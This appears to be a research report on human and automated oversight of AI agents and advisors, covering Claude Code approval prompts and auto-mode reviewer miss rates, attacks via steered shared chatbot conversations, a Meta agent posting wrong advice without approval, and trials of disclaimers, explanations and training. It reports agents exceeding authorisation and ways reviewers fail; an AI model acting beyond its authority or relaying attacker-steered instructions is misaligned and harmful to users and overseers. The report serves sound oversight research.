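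The approval rate alone is much weaker evidence than the experiment. In a session with 60 prompts, one of them dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 59, or 98.3%, while a user who never read anything would approve 100%. When most prompts are harmless, careful and careless users would both have high approval rates. The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't prove that people have become lazier, because the agent may have improved or may now request permission for different things.

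Users reject 3% of prompts, which allows a rough comparison. If Anthropic's testers rejected harmless prompts about as often as ordinary users do, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.8 and their bias (*c*) about −1.5. On that assumption, they had some ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but their very strong tendency to approve hid most of it.

Some users who approve everything also oversee the agent in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers in 2026 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the result afterwards. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic usage analysis that fits this account. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals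 in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Reviewing the result works well for code, which a programmer can restore from an earlier version, but it helps much less with a payment or a leaked password.

The approval rate also leaves out every command that users have exempted from prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules almost as broad, but it doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of users with a rule. Either about 48% or about 24% of users therefore had very broad exemptions. In addition, 62% had at some time turned prompts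 off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts turned off.

A persuaded user is thus only part of the problem with prompts, because for many commands the user no longer gets one.

### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual requests.

Part of the difference arises because users can reject a plan just to revise it. When Claude Code presents a plan, one option is to keep planning and tell the agent what to change. A programmer who likes most of a plan but wants a different file layout would choose that option, so many of the 39% are probably ordinary corrections unrelated to safety. Refusing a single command, by contrast, delays work the user has already asked for.

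Plans are also easier to judge than individual commands. A plan describes the work in ordinary language before it starts, and the user only has to decide whether it is what they wanted. To judge a command in the middle of the task, the user has to understand its technical effects. Users also see far fewer plans than commands, so they have less opportunity to get into the habit of approving them automatically.

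Approving a good plan gives little protection against a compromised agent, which can present one plan and then do something else. According to Anthropic's documentation, the first option in Claude Code's plan prompt normally approves the plan and starts auto mode. The user may then see no further routine prompts.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It included only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

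These projects had real consequences, unlike the testers' assignments. But the comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, or may have set broad exemptions that let harmful commands run without a prompt.

The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, mostly for harmless events, the two modes could have caused serious harm equally often. For example, over the same total number of sessions, manual approval might produce 63 harmful sessions among 1,000 flagged ones, and auto mode 63 among 2,625. Anthropic doesn't report the rate of harm across all sessions, flagged or not, which would avoid this problem.

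### What an automated reviewer can't know

The reviewer's 89% was for clearly dangerous commands. Results were much worse in other tests, on the harder question of whether an action went beyond what the user had authorised.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were not. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks to test the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

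| Test | What the reviewer should have blocked | Share it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues | Actions beyond an ambiguous request | 81% |
| Yang and colleagues, limits unstated | Actions beyond an ambiguous request | 54% to 93%, depending on the product |
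| Yang and colleagues, limits stated | The same actions | 8% to 26%, depending on the product |

Ji and colleagues say their 81% miss rate reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. The 81% includes file edits that the reviewer never examined, but even among the actions it did examine, it missed 70%.

The tests by Yang and colleagues help explain these failures. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't specify that they meant only their own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the action. Of the 143 actions that exceeded the user's authority, 132 broke rules that were not in the request or anything else the agent had read. Stronger AI models did not reliably do better. When the request stated the limits, the reviewer missed far fewer forbidden actions and wrongly blocked fewer permitted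 ones, and agents that repeated the tasks with those limits attempted no forbidden actions. A user would have known whose files they meant, which is the best argument for asking users about unclear requests.

Even with stated limits, Codex's reviewer in one run approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. The experiment involved no attackers.

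Anthropic's evidence on prompt injection comes partly from a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But Claude models also resisted more than 99.9% of the attacks without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

### Whether the reviewer can be persuaded

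In the design that Anthropic described in March, an automated reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, though it might persuade a user.

The user's own words remain a weak point. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer had recognised the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. If an advisor persuades the user to request the harmful action, the consent is real, and the reviewer has less reason to object. Claude Code's reviewer is designed to refuse a few actions even if the user asks for them, such as sending company secrets to an outside service, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally. A reviewer of this kind would not have examined the clerk's payment,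 because the clerk entered it by hand.

If the reviewer blocks an agent's actions three times in a row, or twenty times in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. The user then has to judge requests from an agent that has just proposed several actions the reviewer considered dangerous. The blocks might put the user on guard, but the experiment with 1,053 testers did not test that situation.

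Claude Code sessions now usually start with automated review. By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation listed this setting, called auto mode, as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Some sessions still start with manual approval, including those at organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

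Anthropic likewise recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Reviewing one important change is different from answering dozens of prompts in an afternoon, so this advice doesn't contradict the company's finding that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. An organisation that follows it needs to decide in advance which changes are high-stakes and set aside time to review them using evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

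## Incidents in which people acted on harmful AI advice

The dangerous commands run in real incidents, unlike in Anthropic's experiment. Investigators have to work back from the damage to what the person saw and did, usually without knowing how many others saw the same thing and ignored it.

### A search for more disk space

On 5 December 2025, analysts at the security company Huntress investigated an alert about a Mac that was sending data to an attacker. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the user had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS", opened a ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results and followed its instructions. The analysts had expected to find a phishing email or a fake installer.

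An attacker had created the conversation and made it public on OpenAI's real website. It contained numbered steps in the usual ChatGPT style and an assurance that the clean-up "does not touch your personal data". The user copied a command into Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands, and entered a password when prompted for the "System Password". The command installed a version of Atomic macOS Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and the password gave the malware full control of the computer.

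The search engine, web address and advisor that the user had relied on were all real, but none of them guaranteed that the command was safe.

| What the user trusted | What it vouched for | What the user still didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ranking | The page matched the search and ranked highly | Whether anyone had vetted the advice |
| The address, chatgpt.com | OpenAI hosted the page | Who had steered the conversation, and why |
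| ChatGPT as an advisor | The text came from a ChatGPT conversation | Whether the command did what the text claimed |

Anti-phishing training teaches people to check a page's address before trusting it. Here the address would have passed that check and made the user more confident.

The Mac user read a ChatGPT conversation that someone else had steered, rather than consulting ChatGPT directly. If the user had opened a new conversation and asked what the command did, the attacker would have had no control over the answer, and ChatGPT might well have spotted the danger. But a user who believes that ChatGPT has just recommended a command has little reason to ask it again. Asking again probably wouldn't have helped the clerk, whose assistant was compromised.

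The Mac gave no warning either, because Apple's Gatekeeper, which screens downloaded applications, doesn't inspect commands that a user pastes into Terminal. The last clue was the password request, which didn't look like a genuine macOS dialog, but people expect maintenance tools to ask for a password.

Accounts differ on how the conversation reached the top of the search results. Huntress attributes it to manipulated rankings, while Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* says the attackers paid to promote it. An ad blocker can remove the result as a defence only if it was paid for.

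### From technical advice to a fake error message

Huntress found the same malicious instructions in conversations on Grok, a rival chatbot, and attackers used other AI pages during 2026. In June, *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers were using shared Claude chats to target software developers. The attacks were a form of ClickFix, a trick that shows victims a made-up problem and a "fix" to run on their own computers.

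Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface*, an overview of nine months of such cases, describes someone who searched Google for Claude on a Mac and clicked a sponsored result. The link led to a shared conversation on Claude's real site that was made to look like an Apple Support guide. The victim followed the guide and lost saved passwords, browser cookies and the keys to cloud accounts.

In July, a campaign that hit more than 29 organisations used a different kind of page on the same site. People searching Bing for Claude's desktop app reached what looked like its download page but was an "artifact", a small web page that any Claude user can publish. The download contained software that let the attacker control their computer. Every artifact carries the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified." Anyone who took that in would have known that Claude's web address didn't guarantee the page was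 genuine. Huntress's cases can't show how many people the notice put off, because those people had no incident to report.

In September, attackers published a customised version of ChatGPT called "Plus 5.6" (Arghire, 2026, *Hackers Use ChatGPT Custom GPTs in ClickFix Attacks*; Keverenge, 2026, *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*). Some victims reached it through a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT". Whatever users typed, the bot replied that ChatGPT was having availability problems and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a fake security check with instructions to paste a command into Windows. The command could give the attackers access to the victim's files, screen, webcam and microphone.

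These attacks depended less and less on people trusting the AI as an expert. The December attackers needed readers to believe that ChatGPT knew how to clean up a Mac. The July page offered no advice, only a download at a trusted address, and Plus 5.6 showed an error message. Someone who never takes technical advice from a chatbot could still fall for either, so those two campaigns were closer to phishing than to the clerk's case.

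Headlines have also overstated the link to AI. Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected with the fake security check, but Keverenge reports that Huntress could confirm only two that began with the bot. The rest may have started somewhere unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI removed one version of the bot on 25 September, and researchers found another two days later.

Huntress advises businesses to restrict scripts that users paste in and to allow only approved applications. Both measures can stop the attack even when the user believes the instructions.

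### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

AI advice can cause harm even without an attacker, as an incident at Meta in March 2026 showed. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used one of the company's AI agents to analyse it. The agent was supposed to show its answer only to the engineer, but it posted the answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale. The Information first reported the incident after seeing an internal report, and Meta confirmed it.

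Later accounts disagree on several details:

- The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* put the exposure at almost two hours, while ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at over two.
- Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* and Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) identify the person who followed the advice as the one who had asked the question. The Verge refers only to "an employee".
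- Engadget attributes the information that other problems contributed to the breach to Meta's internal report, and Privacy Guides attributes it to an employee.

The other problems matter most for judging the advice, because without them the same advice might have been harmless. These accounts contain no description of those problems. They also all draw on The Information's article, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

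Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled". This is compatible with the exposure, since people can have access to data without misusing it. Clayton also said that the agent had only posted inaccurate advice, which a human could have done too.

That is a fair description of the damage. Colleagues often give each other wrong answers on forums. The employee, not the agent, changed who could see the data, and a limit on the employee's access would have contained the mistake whoever had given the advice. Nik Kairinos, who runs RAIDS AI, a company that sells an AI safety platform, made much the same point to ITPro from the opposite side of the argument, saying that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

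The reply is weaker as a defence of the agent. An engineer would normally have had a chance to read the agent's analysis before sharing it, but the agent posted it without approval. The Verge points out that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it, and that the engineer may never have planned to post the answer, in which case nobody would have acted on it. But many people in the experiments with mistaken advisors passed wrong answers along, so an engineer's review might not have caught the error.

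Even if a human could have given the same advice, it doesn't follow that one was equally likely to. Only Meta could supply the figures needed to compare the likelihoods, such as how often people and agents give wrong answers on its forums, and how often employees act on wrong answers from each without checking.

Clayton added that the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot, and that the employee's own reply showed this. He offered this in Meta's defence, but it also shows how little a label can do, because the employee followed the advice even though it was correctly labelled.

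Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer had "known better, or did other checks". Landymore, in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, reads this as shifting the blame to human error. The statement does not specify what the other checks were or whether Meta required them. If they were optional, then, like the clerk's phone call, they depended on the judgment of someone who had just accepted the advice.

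### Shopping answers that lead to fake shops

Chatbots also sometimes recommend fake shops when people ask where to buy things. In June 2026, TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found fake shopping sites in ChatGPT's answers. These included clones of well-known brands' defunct websites, designed to steal shoppers' bank details.

In November, a company called Podqi ran a larger test, asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as which websites are best for buying a given brand and whether the brand ships internationally. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that the test covered about 151 brands, from small ones to Lululemon and Birkenstock. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, revived a defunct one or sold knockoffs. Risky sites appeared in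 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away.

Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, gives the total number of answers as 6,795, which is exactly 45 for each of 151 brands. If Podqi divided them equally between the three chatbots, each gave 2,265 answers, and the percentages convert into rough counts:

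| Chatbot | Answers | Answers showing a risky site |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 2,265 | 340 |
| ChatGPT | 2,265 | 181 |
| Gemini | 2,265 | 91 |
| **Total** | **6,795** | **612** |

On that assumption, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site and about 5% recommended one. Most of the warnings came from ChatGPT, which warned about risky sites in 24% of the answers that showed them, or about 43 answers. The overall warning rate was 9%, or about 55 warnings, so Perplexity and Gemini together warned in only about 3% of their risky answers, or about 12. Gemini showed the fewest risky sites, but a shopper who did get one from Gemini probably saw no warning.

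The 15% describes answers to the test's questions, not an ordinary shopper's chance of being cheated when using Perplexity. A different mix of questions would have given different percentages, because questions about a brand's regional websites produced more risky answers than others did, and smaller brands fared worse than large ones. A knockoff also does less harm than a stolen card number. No real shoppers took part, so the test didn't measure whether anyone would have followed the advice.

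These answers fall somewhere between accidental errors and the output of a compromised advisor. An attacker who runs a fake shop doesn't have to break into the chatbot to benefit from its recommendation, because the chatbot may repeat what it finds on the open web. A shopper looking for a small brand may also not know the real web address to compare with the answer.

Podqi's chief executive, Trevor West, advises people to verify a site before entering personal or card details. Asking the same chatbot would be a poor check, since chatbots sometimes even guarantee that the goods are authentic, according to Antipov's headline. An address printed on the brand's packaging would be better, because neither the chatbot nor the fake shop supplied it.

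### How far incident reports can be trusted

The Huntress and Meta cases show that people outside the laboratory do act on harmful advice from AI systems or from pages that look like them. The cases also give fairly good evidence that checks were missing. Whatever the two people were thinking, Gatekeeper did not examine the command on the Mac, and nothing at Meta prevented one employee from exposing the data.

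The reports contain much less information about how often this happens. Securonix, another security company, reports that the July artifact had 7,100 page views before Anthropic removed it. With 29 organisations affected, that is about one for every 245 views. This ratio isn't a success rate, because some views may have come from researchers or repeat visitors, several people in one organisation may have installed the software, and Huntress may not have seen every victim.

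Whether trust in AI caused any of these losses is even harder to establish. Huntress writes that the Mac user believed they were following a trusted assistant, but its report doesn't quote an interview with the user. Huntress also observes that people routinely copy commands from Reddit and Apple's support forums, so the same user might have followed the same instructions there. To find out, researchers would have to show the instructions, with a harmless command substituted, to two comparable groups, one on a forum page and the other in a ChatGPT conversation, and count how many people in each group ran the command.

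People involved in an incident also have reasons to place the blame elsewhere. An employee who has made an expensive mistake may prefer to blame the AI's advice, while the company that built the AI may prefer to blame human error.

Security vendors also have a commercial interest in these reports, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe. Huntress's cases may still be accurate, and other analysts can check the technical identifiers it published. But vendors choose which cases to publicise, and they can only report what their products and analysts detect. Sophos, another security vendor, was unusually open about how unreliable the initial sorting of cases can be. It reviewed 86 customer cases that its staff or systems had tagged as involving AI and confirmed only 34 as hostile activity. In 25 of the others, developers' harmless AI tools had set off an alarm, and the remaining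 27 only contained an AI-related keyword. Sophos also found four genuine cases that the tags had missed.

Public databases also introduce errors. *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an OECD database entry labelled as AI-generated, wrongly describes OpenClaw as Meta's. OpenClaw is an open-source platform that Meta's agent only resembled. More seriously, the entry's summary attributes the exposure to the agent's advice and unapproved action but omits the employee who followed the advice. A researcher searching the summaries for people misled by AI would miss one of the clearest examples.

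The clerk's case would be even easier to miss. Password-stealing software leaves files and network traffic that a security product can find, and Meta had an incident report that a journalist could see. A company that lost £48,000 to a false supplier would probably record the loss as email fraud, and its file would not show that the clerk had asked the assistant unless someone had kept the answer.

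## Trials of warnings, explanations, friction and training

The Meta employee who exposed company data was following advice correctly labeled as written by a bot. Labels are one of several aids meant to improve the user's decision without making it for them. Others show reasons or sources, slow the user down, describe where the system tends to fail, or train people in advance.

An aid can raise people's sensitivity (*d′*), or it can only change their bias (*c*), so that they accept less advice, whether it is good or bad. A change in bias alone can still help against costly fraud, but clerks who keep holding up honest invoices will probably come under pressure to stop.

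### A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes

A general notice is the easiest aid to provide, because a company can write it once and attach it to every answer. It is meant to remind users that the advisor can be wrong, so that they check its advice before acting on it.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, chose between two diagnoses, and then saw feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. A random half of the students also saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the notice and 15.9% of the time with it.

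The trial measured bias, meaning how willing students were to take advice. The researchers wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, and the trial could not have shown that the notice improved anyone's judgment.

Even on that question, the result is inconclusive. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate with the notice could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 32%. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people did in earlier research, and a notice can't do much for readers who already discount advice. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers, who followed most of the wrong advice they asked for, had far more room to improve.

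Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which warning people about AI as a source made them more sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false information that an AI had written. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that organisations that post such disclaimers often promote the same tool as reliable.

A general notice also gives the clerk no reason to pick out the one invoice that matters, because it applies equally to all sixty.

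### Explanations make wrong answers more convincing too

Explanations are supposed to let users inspect an AI's reasoning and catch mistakes in it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta, and the sensitivity and bias calculated from those rates.

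| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The sensitivities are negative because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. For these questions, the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible than the right one.

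Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, and hardly changed their ability to tell the two apart. Explanations also reduced follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came with nothing else, 65% of responses included a follow-up question the person would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. Asking a follow-up question was one of the seven points at which someone could have stopped the clerk's payment.

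Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that gave the error away. One paired the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident and only on certain questions, so other differences between the questions may account for part of that gap.

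### What a source is worth when the attacker controls it

Sources helped more than explanations did. With sources alone, people agreed with Theta more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong. They still accepted more than two-thirds of its wrong answers, and sources made them more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people clicked in 26% of the cases where they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may also have been more careful in other ways. Both groups got most of these questions wrong, even though the linked sources were relevant and usually accurate.

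Kim and colleagues stress that their sources were real and warn that worthless sources could make a false answer look more trustworthy. This matters in an attack because a forged source will convince most people if they don't open it.

Opening a cited source may not help. If the clerk's AI assistant had cited its sources, the links might have led to genuine company files that did not prove who owned the account.

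| Source the assistant cites | Who can change it | What the clerk learns by opening it |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice and its covering email | Whoever sent them | The assistant copied the account number correctly |
| The company's supplier record | Staff with editing rights, and perhaps the assistant | What the record contains today |
| The bank's own record of the account holder | The bank | Whether the account belongs to the supplier |

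A citation lets the user check that the advisor has reported a document faithfully. The document can establish the claim only if neither the advisor nor the person asking for money could have written it. Even the bank's record is reliable only if the clerk opens it without using the advisor's link, which could lead to a fake copy.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Interface designers can also add friction, a deliberate obstacle between the user and the advice. One example is the cognitive forcing function, which makes people think about a problem before they can defer to the AI.

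The best-known trial is reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The researchers analysed responses from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times in four. Some designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, called forcing designs, made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or commit to an answer first.

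When the AI gave wrong advice about which ingredient to remove, friction reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48% and raised the share who chose correctly from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so friction recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Friction did not raise overall accuracy, which was 57% with the forcing designs and 56% with plain explanations. Those averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. On that estimate, sensitivity rose modestly, from about 0.2 to 0.5, and people became less inclined to accept advice in general.

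Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the advisor is wrong. When the AI was wrong one time in four, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. If it had been wrong one time in a hundred and people had responded the same way, friction would have lowered overall accuracy by nearly five percentage points. A company that judged friction by everyday accuracy would probably remove it, even if it was meant to stop a rare and expensive fraud.

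Friction also works only if the user has useful information to think about. A person can look at a plate of food again and notice the rice, but a clerk checking new bank details still has only the invoice and the email after waiting 30 seconds or writing down a first opinion.

### The plainest of three interventions did best

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three aids with ordinary AI advice in a trial of 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o and then answered again.

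One group's advice ended with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw coloured highlighting on words the model had generated with less certainty. A third group received advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

The table covers the logic questions on which the advice conflicted with a person's first answer.

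| Aid | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Highlighting and unstated answers clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong advice. People in those groups also accepted right advice less often, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance. Only the disclaimer reliably improved appropriate reliance, which Bo and colleagues defined as the rate of accepting right advice divided by the rate of accepting wrong advice.

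A reminder to check could help with the logic questions because a careful reader could find the right answers in the text. The ambiguous medical cases contained no such answers, which may explain why the notice made no difference to medical students.

The evidence that the disclaimer worked is also weak. Bo and colleagues compared that ratio twelve times, for each of three aids on the logic questions and on three ways of scoring the jars, and only this comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.04). One such result among twelve would not be surprising even if no aid worked. Bo and colleagues also expect users to learn to ignore a fixed disclaimer. Their participants saw it four times, while a clerk might see it sixty times a day.

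In the jar task, withholding the AI's final number made people less likely to accept its advice but no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful. In one analysis, Bo and colleagues counted any movement towards the AI's number as reliance. By that measure, withholding the number cut reliance on helpful advice from 91% to 67% and on unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, apparently because some people decided that the arithmetic wasn't worth doing. Sensitivity was about 0.3 whether or not the number was withheld.

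On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they handled it correctly, so confidence was a poor guide to who had judged well. Every participant had to answer before seeing any advice, which is itself a forcing function. The results therefore show what an aid adds for people who have already thought about the problem, whereas the clerk asked the assistant first.

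### Telling people where the system fails

A company that knows its assistant's weak spots can describe them to users. The aim is for users to doubt the assistant only when doubt is warranted, which better sensitivity requires.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested descriptions of an AI's failures with 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked without AI, a second had an AI, and a third had the AI and descriptions of its failures. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 95% of the 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one set of five difficult items and 20% of another. On the difficult items, the third group saw a warning, for example that the system confuses these two types of bird 80% of the time.

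People with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone at spotting fake reviews (by about 14 points) and identifying birds (by about 8), but not at labelling satellite images. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the descriptions from the effect of having an AI. Compared with people who had only the AI, people who also had the descriptions did not have reliably higher overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

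The descriptions clearly helped on one of the six difficult sets, which contained two kinds of woodpecker. People who had only the AI accepted its mistakes, while those who read the description corrected them about as well as people working alone. Blanchard and colleagues write that the descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance "across three domains", which is more than these results support.

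Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the review descriptions failed because readers couldn't act on them. Someone who learns that the AI often misjudges short reviews still can't tell whether a particular short review is fake, whereas someone warned about woodpeckers can look at the bird. A useful description for the clerk would therefore include both the weakness and the remedy. For example, the assistant sometimes reports bank details as verified after comparing the invoice only with the email it came with, so the clerk should phone the supplier.

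Descriptions carry a risk in an attack. Cabrera and colleagues found signs that people relied more on the AI for items with no description, apparently because they took the absence of a warning as reassurance. That helped in the experiment, where the AI was right on 95% of those items. But an attacker can make an assistant fail where it has never failed before, and users may be least guarded there.

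### Phishing training in a hospital

Companies that worry about manipulation often train their employees. The best evidence on whether training works comes from a phishing trial that Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran at UC San Diego Health and reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent ten different fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. In four randomly chosen groups, those who failed by clicking on the link then saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or about the email they had just fallen for. In a control group, they saw only an error page.

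Trained employees failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email made a far bigger difference. About 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy, according to HR Dive. Training gave no visible protection against the vacation email, which was the most tempting. The four trained groups failed between 29.9% and 32.0% of the time on it, and the control group failed 31.0% of the time.

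A small average improvement does little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. In the control group, the average failure rate across the ten emails was about 13.8%. If ten untrained employees receive such an email and decide independently, there is a 77% chance that at least one will click. Lowering each person's failure rate by 1.7 percentage points reduces that chance to 72%.

The hospital also required a yearly security awareness course. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had completed it and how often they failed.

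This is partly because employees barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions after a failed test ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. With static pages, each additional completed session was associated with a 15% higher chance of failing.

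The trial counted clicks on simulated phishing emails but did not measure how employees treated real ones. Even the gain of 1.7 points may therefore reflect more suspicion of all email rather than a better ability to recognize fraud. The researchers recommended technical measures such as two-factor authentication and password managers. A password manager fills in a password only on the correct website, even if the user believes a fake one is real.

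### How far the phishing results carry over

Some of the hospital's difficulties would probably affect training about AI advisors too. Employees treat security as secondary to their work, and a short course on any subject is unlikely to change that. The strength of the deception should also matter at least as much as it did with email.

Other differences suggest that training people to recognise bad AI advice would be harder. A false answer from an assistant may have none of the visible flaws that phishing lessons teach people to spot. The hospital also knew at once who had clicked and could show the training while the mistake was fresh, whereas a company often doesn't learn for weeks that an employee accepted bad advice. Immediate feedback may be what people need most, since feedback and pay together made participants better at telling good AI advice from bad in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

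Direct trials of training against misleading AI are hard to find. The two trials with physicians who had received AI training, including the one NEJM Clinician summarised, had no untrained group, so neither could measure the training's effect.

Ho and colleagues tested only whether people clicked, so the hospital trial also provides no evidence against training people to carry out a procedure. A clerk trained to phone about every change of bank details doesn't have to recognise a false assurance.

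### Seven positive, five negative and six without clear effect

Raees and Papangelis tallied how interventions affected appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. They counted seven positive results, five negative results and six with no explicit effect.

| Influence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing, a second opinion, explanations that lay out deductive reasoning |
| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
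| No clear effect | Explanations by example or by feature, showing the AI's uncertainty |

The tally is a rough guide at best. Several of the negative entries test conditions such as task difficulty, not aids, so their results describe when people rely badly on advice. One study appears in both the positive and negative rows because it varied both the effort of checking and the difficulty of the task. The tally also gives large and small trials equal weight.

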